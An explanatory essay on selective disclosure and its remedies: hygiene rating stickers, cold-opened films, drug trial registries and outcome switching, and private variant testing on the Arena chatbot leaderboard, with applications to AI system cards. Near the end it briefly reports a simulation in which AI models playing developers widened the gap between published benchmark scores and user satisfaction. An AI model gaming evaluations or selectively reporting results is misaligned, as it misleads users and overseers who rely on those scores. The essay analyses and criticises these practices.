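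English businesses chose whether to display their ratings much as the theory of partial disclosure predicts. Of those rated 5, 81% displayed their sticker, compared with 51% of those rated 4 and 29% of those rated 3. In Wales and Northern Ireland, where the law requires display, it hardly varied with the rating. The samples of badly rated businesses are tiny, but the pattern is clear. The law covers premises but not websites, and its effect seems limited to premises, since Welsh businesses were no more likely than English ones to show their ratings on their websites.

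English businesses also overstated how visible their stickers were. In a telephone survey for the same research, 86% said customers could clearly see the sticker.

Because so few English businesses have ratings of 0 to 2 (about 3%), the agency ran a separate audit of 413 of them. Only 71 displayed a sticker, and only one of those stickers was valid. Of the 71, 42% showed a 5 and 37% showed a 4. Most of the invalid stickers seem to have come from an earlier inspection, so they were probably accurate once. A customer at the door could not easily tell that a newer, worse result existed. An AI developer could mislead readers in the same way by citing a good test result from an earlier version of its model.

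In England, a missing sticker is a reason for a customer to be wary, but hardly to assume the worst. Among 100 businesses, about 75 would have a 5, which is close to the figure in the agency's survey, and 30 would have no sticker. Around 14 of those 30 would be top-rated, and at most three would be rated 2 or below. A missing sticker therefore raises the chance of a rating of 2 or below from 3% to at most 10%.

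Some businesses have innocent reasons for not displaying their rating, which makes it harder to tell which others are hiding a poor one. When the agency asked 73 English businesses why they didn't display theirs, 26% said they had nowhere suitable to put it and 18% said they had never received a sticker. A fifth said a better rating would encourage them to display it. Some businesses may also be withholding ratings that would help them, since 47% of those in England considered only a 5 good enough to display, although most customers are content with a 4.

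The Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2 FHRS Wave 10* surveyed 4,804 adults between October 2024 and February 2025. Among those who had heard of the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme (FHRS), 93% said they would still eat at a business rated 4 and 60% at one rated 3, while 82% said they would not eat at one rated 2. If a business had no rating sticker on display, 58% said they would be less likely to eat there, and 49% said they would worry that it was hiding a poor rating.

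Many people can therefore interpret silence sceptically when asked. Their questionnaire answers don't show whether they do so at the door of a business, and only 44% of respondents had checked any rating in the previous year. On these answers, a business with a rating of 2 loses more customers by displaying it than by keeping quiet, while one with a 4 would probably do better to display it, so unravelling stops partway down the scale.

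### Films withheld from critics

Film studios rarely have an innocent reason for silence, though restaurants can. Studios normally show a film to critics before its release so that reviews are ready in time. Sometimes they refuse, which the trade calls a cold opening. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* explains why neither the cost of disclosure nor missing evidence can account for much of this silence. A screening costs thousands of dollars, against a median production budget of $35 million, and studios generally know how good a film is because they have already shown it to test audiences.

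In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films. They found that cold opening, which means releasing a film without first showing it to critics, was associated with 10 to 30% more domestic box office revenue after controlling for quality and other differences between films. If audiences had correctly inferred that cold-opened films were bad, there should have been no premium.

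Fans were also disappointed by cold-opened films. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, report that people who rated films online gave cold-opened ones about half a point less out of ten than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, as one would expect if inflated hopes had led some of the audience to buy tickets. The box-office premium for cold opening was smaller abroad, particularly in Mexico, where films typically opened later and American reviews were already available.

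To explain this, the researchers used a model in which people follow the unravelling argument for only a limited number of steps. A moviegoer who takes no steps assumes that an unreviewed film is average, and those who take more steps expect something worse. A model in which most moviegoers stop after a few steps fitted the data better than one in which they are fully rational, and the estimated number of steps was close to what other researchers had found in laboratory games.

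Silence may still not be what causes the premium. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they may choose ones that would have sold well anyway. Brown and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing cold-opened films with others that were similarly likely to open cold, and the premium rose to 35–55%. They also considered whether a brilliant trailer might explain both the secrecy and the sales. If it did, heavy marketing should have helped cold-opened films more than others, but it helped them less.

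The premium is clear only in the later years, which is harder to explain. From 2000 to 2005, studios withheld 43 of 778 films (about 6%), and the premium was not statistically significant. From 2006 to 2009, they withheld 93 of 525 (about 18%), and the premium was large. The early sample may be too small to show a premium. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first overestimated their audience, then noticed that unreviewed films did fine, while moviegoers learned more slowly. That is plausible, but the pattern would be similar if studios had simply become better at selecting films.

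Some moviegoers probably didn't reason badly about a studio's silence, because they didn't know about it. A poster and a start time don't show whether critics saw the film before its release. Brown and colleagues accept that a survey would likely find many people unaware that a film had opened without advance screenings for critics.

### When a label becomes compulsory

A disclosure law provides another way to test whether buyers infer what silent sellers are hiding. If they had already done so, forcing those sellers to disclose it would not change what buyers do.

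Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, applied this test to salad dressing in American supermarkets. Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, nutrition labels were voluntary. Every low-fat dressing had one, and most of the fattier dressings did not. Unravelling therefore occurred only among the low-fat dressings, and the dressings without labels still varied a great deal in fat content. After the law required labels on all dressings, sales of the fattiest ones fell significantly.

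The result could have occurred even if shoppers had not been naive. A perfectly sceptical shopper who couldn't tell unlabelled dressings apart would have treated them all as equally fatty, so labels would hurt the fattiest and help the rest. A loss for the silent sellers as a group would reveal naivety.

Frondel, Gerster and Vance (2020), in *The Power of Mandatory Quality Disclosure*, studied German property advertisements under a rule that made owners disclose their home's energy efficiency. Owners lowered their asking prices when they disclosed it, and the reduction was especially large among those who would have stayed silent without the rule. This suggests that buyers had not been fully discounting silence, because if they had, those owners should have had little reason, on average, to ask for less. But asking prices are not sale prices, and owners may have misjudged what buyers believed.

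The USDA Economic Research Service found that mandatory disclosure of harmful ingredients can also lead manufacturers to reformulate their food. The US required trans fat labels from 2006, and blood levels of trans fats among American adults fell between 1999 and 2010. Some of the fall may be due to changes in what people chose to buy, and some may have come before the rule.

### Who punishes silence

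An audience would be most sceptical of silence if it knew which results ought to exist and regularly learned what earlier silences had concealed. The guessing game provides fairly direct evidence that such feedback helps. The evidence that expertise itself helps is weaker, since none of these studies compares experts with ordinary buyers. An expert's main advantage is probably knowing what to look for, as a health inspector would in a restaurant.

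Professional readers of AI safety reports meet some of these conditions. A researcher or journalist who follows a handful of developers reads several system cards a year and can notice when a test in the last card is missing from the new one. But these readers get much less feedback than a player who sees the hidden number after each round, because a withheld test result may never come out. They also have no equivalent of the hygiene scheme's public database, where anyone can look up a rating that a restaurant has left off its door. They are likely to be suspicious when a developer leaves out a well-known test that every developer is expected to run, but to miss the omission of a test that only the developer knows about.

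Most people who use a chatbot are probably more like the moviegoers. They are unlikely to read the system card or compare it with the previous one, so an omission doesn't directly hurt their opinion of the developer. Expert criticism can still reach them through the press or through companies that buy AI for their staff, but a developer that expects most customers to miss an omission has the same reason to keep quiet as a studio with a bad film. A regulator that can delay a release is in a stronger position because the developer has to satisfy it even if customers are trusting, but the regulator still has to know which results to ask for.

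## Antidepressant trials and the trial registry

To win approval for a new drug, a company must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its Phase II trials (smaller, earlier tests of safety and benefit) and Phase III trials (larger tests). The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so it knows which results to ask for, and the company can't later pretend that a failed trial never happened. Doctors mostly rely on journals, and for a long time they had no list of the trials that companies had started.

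Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, used the FDA's files to identify results that doctors would not have seen in journals. They searched the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive outcome, and 3 were published with their real outcome.

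A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 of 51 trials as positive (94%), while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%).

Missing trials and misleading articles both contributed to the gap. If journals had published all 74 trials but kept the 11 misleading articles, 49 of 74 trials would have looked positive, or 66%. If the missing trials had stayed unpublished but every article had been accurate, 37 of 51 would have looked positive, or 73%. Either correction alone would have closed at least half of the gap, but closing it completely would have required both.

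The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they did in the FDA's data. Effect size is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo (a dummy pill), divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the trials with unfavorable results or editors had rejected them.

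Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the comparison with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) appeared as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs by the update's slightly different count. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data, so the inflation was 0.05, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. The inflation disappears if one counts only the doses that the FDA clearly approved.

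Much of the remaining concealment concerned one drug, vilazodone. Journals published its two positive trials but none of its five negative ones. Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in an article that pooled them. The article reached a significant result by using a different method from the planned one to handle patients who dropped out.

The update also gives each trial's public registry number, if it had one. All 22 trials with a number reached a journal in some form, including the two in the pooled article. Six of the eight trials without a number never reached a journal. This suggests a link between registration and publication, but five of those six are vilazodone trials, so the pattern may reflect one drug's history as much as any effect of registration.

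### How registration works

A trial registry is a public database that lists trials before anyone knows how they will turn out. The main American one is ClinicalTrials.gov, which Congress created through a 1997 law and which opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, list what an entry must contain. A typical registration goes like this:

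1. Before enrolling the first patient, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) enters the trial's purpose, design and locations, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the main measure of success, such as patients' depression scores after eight weeks.
2. The registry records the date. The sponsor can edit the entry later, but anyone can still read the earlier versions.
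3. Once the sponsor has collected the data for the primary outcome, it has a year to submit summary results.
4. The National Library of Medicine reviews the quality of the submission.
5. Readers can compare any journal article about the trial with the original entry.

Few sponsors registered their trials at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and Turner and colleagues report that the registration rate rose by 73% within five months that year.

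The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 then made registration a legal requirement for most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices. According to UW Clinical Trials' *FDA releases their first public Notice of Noncompliance to a Principal Investigator*, sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, slightly later than the editors allow, and submit results within a year of the date in step 3. Those who don't can face fines of up to $10,000 a day and lose federal health funding. The detailed regulations came much later, and the results requirement effectively applied to all covered trials only from January 2018.

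Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role in improving the reporting of antidepressant trials. They also concede that reporting might have improved substantially without the rules, because antidepressants had attracted so many lawsuits and so much critical research.

### Heart trials before and after

Kaplan and Irvin looked for an effect of registration in 55 large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Each tested a drug or dietary supplement and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which were registered in advance, 2 (8%) did.

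One explanation is that researchers in the earlier period measured many things and then called whichever came out best the main measure. Seven of the 30 earlier articles didn't say what the main measure was. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If their researchers could have picked the main measure after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, close to the 57% of the earlier period.

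Kaplan and Irvin argue against several other explanations. The later trials might have compared new treatments with effective older ones, which makes a benefit harder to show, but the share with a placebo group barely changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry funding was common in the later trials and should have made success more likely. Selective publication is unlikely to explain the high earlier rate, because journals publish nearly all trials of this size.

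The trials' main measures also changed. More than half of the earlier trials relied on an indirect measure, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with only about four of the later ones. This doesn't seem to explain the drop, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, roughly 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

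Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. NHLBI staff also became directly involved in most of the trials. Every trial in the later group was registered and none in the earlier group was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they cannot show causation.

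The 8% also looks low compared with other large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main measure. The two groups of trials differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that registration was not the only reason the later heart trials had a low success rate.

### Switching outcomes

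Registering a trial's main measure in advance does little good if the published article reports a different one, a practice called outcome switching. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for this and similar discrepancies in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a standard under which authors should report every outcome they planned and declare any changes.

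The team compared each of 67 trials with the plan written before it started. This took one to seven hours per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the standard. The articles left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial.

The 87% figure probably overstates the problem, since a single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count as needing a correction. Primary outcomes fared better, with 76% correctly reported. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, authors correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, yet 20 of the 22 trials needed a correction.

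Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review that gives a better idea of how common the serious cases are. In the typical study it covered, 31% of trials had some discrepancy in the main measure. Eight of the studies examined the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in half of the trials.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected. Registration let outsiders find the discrepancies, but only the journals could correct their articles, and they left most of them uncorrected.

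### Results that never arrive

The 2007 law should have made journals less important by requiring sponsors to submit results to the registry whether or not a journal publishes them, but many sponsors do not comply. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, an early check, found that sponsors had reported results for only 13.4% of trials within a year of completion, and for 38.3% at any time up to September 2013.

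DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, did a similar check after the detailed regulations took effect. They examined 4,209 trials with results due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors reported 41% of them on time, and the rate stopped improving in July 2018, according to the journalist Julie Steenhuysen. InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished* says 64% had results when late reports are included, leaving 36% with none. DeVito and colleagues think lack of enforcement is the likely reason for the poor compliance.

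Enforcement begins with a pre-notice, a letter asking the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If that fails, the FDA can issue a formal notice, which stays public permanently even if the sponsor later complies (CU Anschutz, *Q & A*). Fines can follow if the sponsor does nothing for 30 days. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, as of April 24, 2026.

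Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start fining sponsors. In February 2024, the FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion (FDA, 2024; Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results, and asked them to comply voluntarily (FDA, 2026). King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) adds that 29.6% of the trials the FDA analysed had no results. That may be an improvement on the 36% from 2019, but the FDA did not say what period its analysis covered.

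The FDA sent its most recent noncompliance letters to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). The European Medicines Agency has also begun enforcing European rules on disclosing results (GMJ News, 2026, *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*).

The FDA issued eight formal notices in about five years, while thousands of trials were overdue, so a sponsor can reasonably expect nothing worse than a letter. A $10,000 daily fine would often exceed the cost of disclosing, but a sponsor will discount it heavily if the FDA almost never imposes it.

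Results don't always go missing for strategic reasons, though. The 2013 check found that industry-funded trials met their legal obligations more often than trials with government or university funding, although companies usually have more money at stake. Many university researchers have probably moved on to the next project. Their failure to report makes it harder to tell which sponsors are hiding something. Sellers with no evidence have a similar effect in Dye's model.

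### Success rates from one phase to the next

The results that sponsors do submit can also reveal selection. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, studied the p-values of main measures in the registry. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the drug has no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when this is below 5%. If researchers were adjusting disappointing results to make them significant, many p-values would fall just below 5%. Adda and colleagues found no such cluster in the registry, although other studies have found one in journal articles.

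They did find that the share of significant results in industry trials rose from 46% in Phase II to 71% in Phase III. In trials by universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors, the share was 35% in both phases.

Companies might be hiding failed Phase III trials, but abandoning drugs that do badly in Phase II also raises the success rate of the drugs that remain. Abandoning them saves money and spares patients a pointless trial, so nobody should want to discourage it.

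To separate the two explanations, Adda and colleagues matched Phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the Phase II result, and used this to predict how often the surviving drugs would succeed in Phase III. For the ten largest companies, the success rate rose by 21.9 percentage points between phases, and the prediction accounted for all but 3.4 points, a remainder that was not statistically significant. For smaller companies, the rate rose by 25.8 points, of which 18.4 remained unexplained.

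The number of Phase III results from smaller companies also jumps at the threshold for significance, as would happen if some failures were missing. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. Their estimate assumes that a drug does about as well in Phase III as in a similar Phase II trial, so the unexplained part could partly reflect differences between trials that the data don't capture. Still, the registry and the law seem to have worked much better on large companies than on small ones.

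### Accepting a study before its results exist

Registration doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a study because its result is dull, so researchers still have a motive to find something exciting. Registered reports are meant to remove that motive. Researchers submit their question and methods before doing the study, and the journal provisionally decides whether to publish on that basis alone. Turner and colleagues say that more than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, though major medical journals were slower to do so.

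Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary articles and found that the registered reports supported their hypotheses far less often. Some of this difference may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they already doubt. But one would also expect this difference if authors no longer needed a positive result to get published.

Economists can register an experiment without saying in detail how they will analyse it, which leaves them free to try many analyses and report the best. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found that registration did little to reduce signs of selective reporting unless it included a detailed plan. Proposals to preregister AI evaluations face the same problem, because a developer that registers only "a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge" could still choose the questions, the scoring and the model version later.

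Jagadeesan and Viviano raise an objection to accepting studies on their design alone. Readers have limited attention, and a journal that ignores results will use up some of it on findings that change nobody's decisions. This is a fair point about journals, but it applies less to a registry, where a dull result can remain unread until someone needs it. A failed trial of a drug already on sale also matters to the doctors who prescribe it.

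### Could open data replace preregistration?

Rubin doubts that even a detailed plan adds much, and distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Preregistration provides historical transparency, which lets readers see how a study departed from its plan. Contemporary transparency lets them see how the study compares with other reasonable ways of doing it. Researchers can provide this by explaining their choices, sharing their data and materials, and checking that the conclusions hold up under other sensible analyses. If a researcher planned to use Test A and then used Test B, Rubin thinks readers should care more about whether B is a good test than about why the plan changed.

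Rubin expects reviewers to notice if a relevant hypothesis is missing, because its relevance makes it an obvious alternative. This is fairly persuasive for a single study with open data, but less so when whole studies are missing, because a reviewer can't work out from one trial's data how many other trials the company ran. The makers of the older antidepressants could have shared the data behind every journal article, and readers would still not have known about the 22 unpublished negative trials.

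Contemporary transparency also requires more expertise from readers. Most people could notice that a trial's main measure has changed, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the new one is as good as the planned one. Requiring both registration and contemporary transparency seems better than choosing between them, since a registry entry costs little compared with a trial.

### Which part does the work

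Knowing how many trials exist is probably the best protection against trials disappearing, because it makes missing results visible even without fines. For example, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* tracks overdue trials by sponsor, which would be impossible without a registry. This fits Gao's finding that sellers can't get away with trimming their data when buyers know how much there was. But a known count is less useful when many results are overdue for innocent reasons, because readers can't infer much from any one gap.

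A count also doesn't expose trials published in a misleading form, like the 11 older antidepressant trials. Readers can recognise those only if the researchers fixed a main measure in advance. The heart trials suggest that this matters a great deal, since about half of the later ones could have claimed a success if their researchers had been free to choose the measure afterwards. But the COMPare results show that authors often depart from their plans even when those plans are public.

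Someone has to check, and the evidence suggests that checking works best when the sponsor needs something from the checker. Journal editors couldn't fine anyone, but they could refuse to publish unregistered trials, and registrations rose within months. Companies give the FDA complete results when they want a drug approved. The agency has much less success getting results into the public registry, where it has to pursue sponsors who may want nothing further from it.

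The checker must also be willing to reject trials that break the rule. Turner and colleagues report that many journals that claim to support the editors' rule still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

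## Private testing on a chatbot leaderboard

A company can disclose its model's results selectively even on a public leaderboard, where someone else runs the test. The best-known leaderboard for chatbots is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. AI companies often cite its rankings when they release a model. Some of them first tested many versions there in private and published the score of only the one they chose.

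### From votes to a score

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that it beats model $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

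The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like chess's Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51%.

Scores are noisy because each model gets a limited number of votes. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

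### The Llama 4 release

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its launch post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when the leaderboard site tested it, as The Decoder (2025) reported a few days later.

In a statement that Willison also quotes, the site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters. The Decoder later reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

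### The private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested many more versions than the one it advertised. They studied about 2 million battles (pairs of answers that users voted on), covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find models in private testing, they collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded how the unnamed models answered questions about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

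Providers didn't have to publish these variants' scores. Singh and colleagues never saw them, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that users were seeing one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. That is a reason to read the study carefully, but the operator did not dispute the 27 variants in its reply.

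Private variants also give a company data, because it can see every prompt users send to the models it hosts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Past prompts help a developer prepare for future ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests against one of Meta's older models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the copy with the most Arena data did slightly worse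 than the one with none. Because an AI judge picked the ArenaHard winners, the experiment shows that Arena data help with Arena-style prompts but not how many points they would add on the live site.

### Picking the best of N

Suppose a developer submits $N$ equally good variants, and each score equals the true value plus an independent normal error with standard error $s$. The chance that all $N$ scores fall less than $x$ standard errors above the true value is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance for a single score. The median top score is the point where $\Phi(x)^N$ equals one half. For $N = 10$, $\Phi(x) = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933$, so the median is about 1.50 standard errors above the true value. For $N = 27$, it is about 1.95 standard errors above. The average top score is slightly higher because a few lucky scores pull it up.

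| Variants tested | Average excess of the top score | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56$s$ | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85$s$ | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54$s$ | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00$s$ | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25$s$ | 25 | 14 |

The table assumes independent errors, and it should be roughly right for Arena, where each variant gets its own prompts and voters. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same provider in a public set of 135,632 battles. On a fixed set of questions, related models tend to fail together, and Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants may then need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

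Singh and colleagues tested the effect of noise by submitting the same model twice without telling the operator. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlap. If these are the usual 95% margins, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But with noise of this size, a developer that can keep the better of two such scores gains 6 points on average without improving the model.

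### Luck and real improvement

A developer's variants usually differ in quality, so picking the top scorer also tends to pick a better model. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a difference in quality.

If the variants' true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$ points, their scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$. On average, a fraction

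$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. With $\tau = 20$, $s = 10$ and 27 variants, the top score is about 45 points above the average variant's, of which 36 points are real and 9 are luck. If the variants were equally good, the lead would be 20 points and all of it would be luck.

This helps explain why the two sides disagree about how much private testing matters. LMArena puts the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and says any larger gain must come from a better model. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Those two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since more variants should produce a larger gain. Both also include real differences between variants, so neither measures luck alone.

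LMArena seems right about how much luck affects the scores, but its argument that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model is weaker. "Best" here means preferred by Arena's voters, and the experimental Llama 4 shows how far a model can be tailored to them. A company with one submission must also choose its variant without the voters' feedback, and may rank below a rival whose models are worse on average. This matters little to someone choosing a chatbot to talk to, but it could mislead an investor who uses the ranking to judge which company is ahead.

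A few points of luck can change the order at the top of the leaderboard. Yang and Chen found that most neighbouring top models were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors apart. The leader was ahead by 2.47 standard errors, which passes the usual threshold of 1.64. But if its developer had picked it from 27 variants, a simple correction that divides the 5% error rate by 27 would raise the threshold to 2.90. The lead would then no longer be statistically significant.

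### The operator's reply and the rules in 2026

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that only a few providers seemed to know about this option. Both may be true, in which case the policy was open to every provider but did little for those that hadn't heard of it.

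The operator promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The original selection doesn't bias the new votes, but if the old votes still count, the new ones reduce the inflation without removing it. In LMArena's example, a score is inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes, and 2,000 new votes would leave about 7 points of inflation. Removing 90% of the original inflation would take 27,000 new votes, by which time most of the launch publicity would be over.

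Arena's policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test multiple unreleased variants under anonymous labels, with no limit on the number except the site's capacity. Arena sends the results privately to the developer, who can withdraw a variant early. If the developer releases the model, its score is preliminary until the model receives enough new votes, a number the policy doesn't specify. This rule now applies no matter how many variants the developer tested. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

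The policy is much stricter about the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A developer that wants a score at launch, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Once testing of a public model starts, the developer cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

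Arena's customers now include the companies it ranks. In September 2025 LMArena launched a paid evaluation service for AI labs, developers and other businesses. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026), its revenue was running at 100 million dollars a year by June 2026, and customers paid by usage. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use its evaluations. The policy doesn't state whether private leaderboard tests are part of the paid service. Even if they aren't, Arena has a commercial reason to avoid rules that its largest customers dislike.

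*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which developers pay for each submission and keep the best score. The gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened slightly in both runs where AI models played the companies. Two runs can only suggest a direction, and the result isn't surprising, because the simulation was designed to add the inflation that comes from picking the best score.

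### Rules that would remove the problem

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. This would show how many variants each company tested, as a registry does for drug trials. Someone who saw 27 scores from one company would know to discount the highest. The main drawback is that developers would have to reveal unsuccessful experiments, and some might test less on Arena. The public would lose little if they did, since it never sees those results now. Arena could also keep the variants anonymous until the final model is released.

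"The Leaderboard Illusion" also suggests a cap on how many private variants a developer can test at a time, for example three. Luck raises the best of three scores by $0.85s$ on average, compared with $2.00s$ for the best of 27. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine batches of three, so the cap would have to cover all the variants tested before a release.

Adjusting scores for the number of tries is difficult because subtracting $2.00s$ from the best of 27 is correct only if the variants are equally good. In the earlier example, it would take off 20 points when only 9 were luck. Arena could adjust more accurately because it has all the scores and can estimate how much the variants really differ. Outsiders don't know the number of tries, so Yang and Chen propose calculating how many hidden tries a published lead could survive. They also recommend that leaderboards ask developers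 for the number of candidates and for a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results.

Some inflation would remain even if every developer submitted only one model, because a leaderboard puts the luckiest scores at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this inflation by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, their correction lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this correction. The method uses only models on the leaderboard, so it cannot correct for variants that a developer tested and withheld.

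The simplest way to correct for luck is to discard the votes from private testing and score each released model only on new ones. The score would then be unbiased no matter how many variants the developer had tried, and nobody would need to know the number. Arena probably gets enough votes to do this. Angelopoulos says in *$100M in eight months* that its users have cast more than 82 million. Developers would dislike waiting longer for a launch score.

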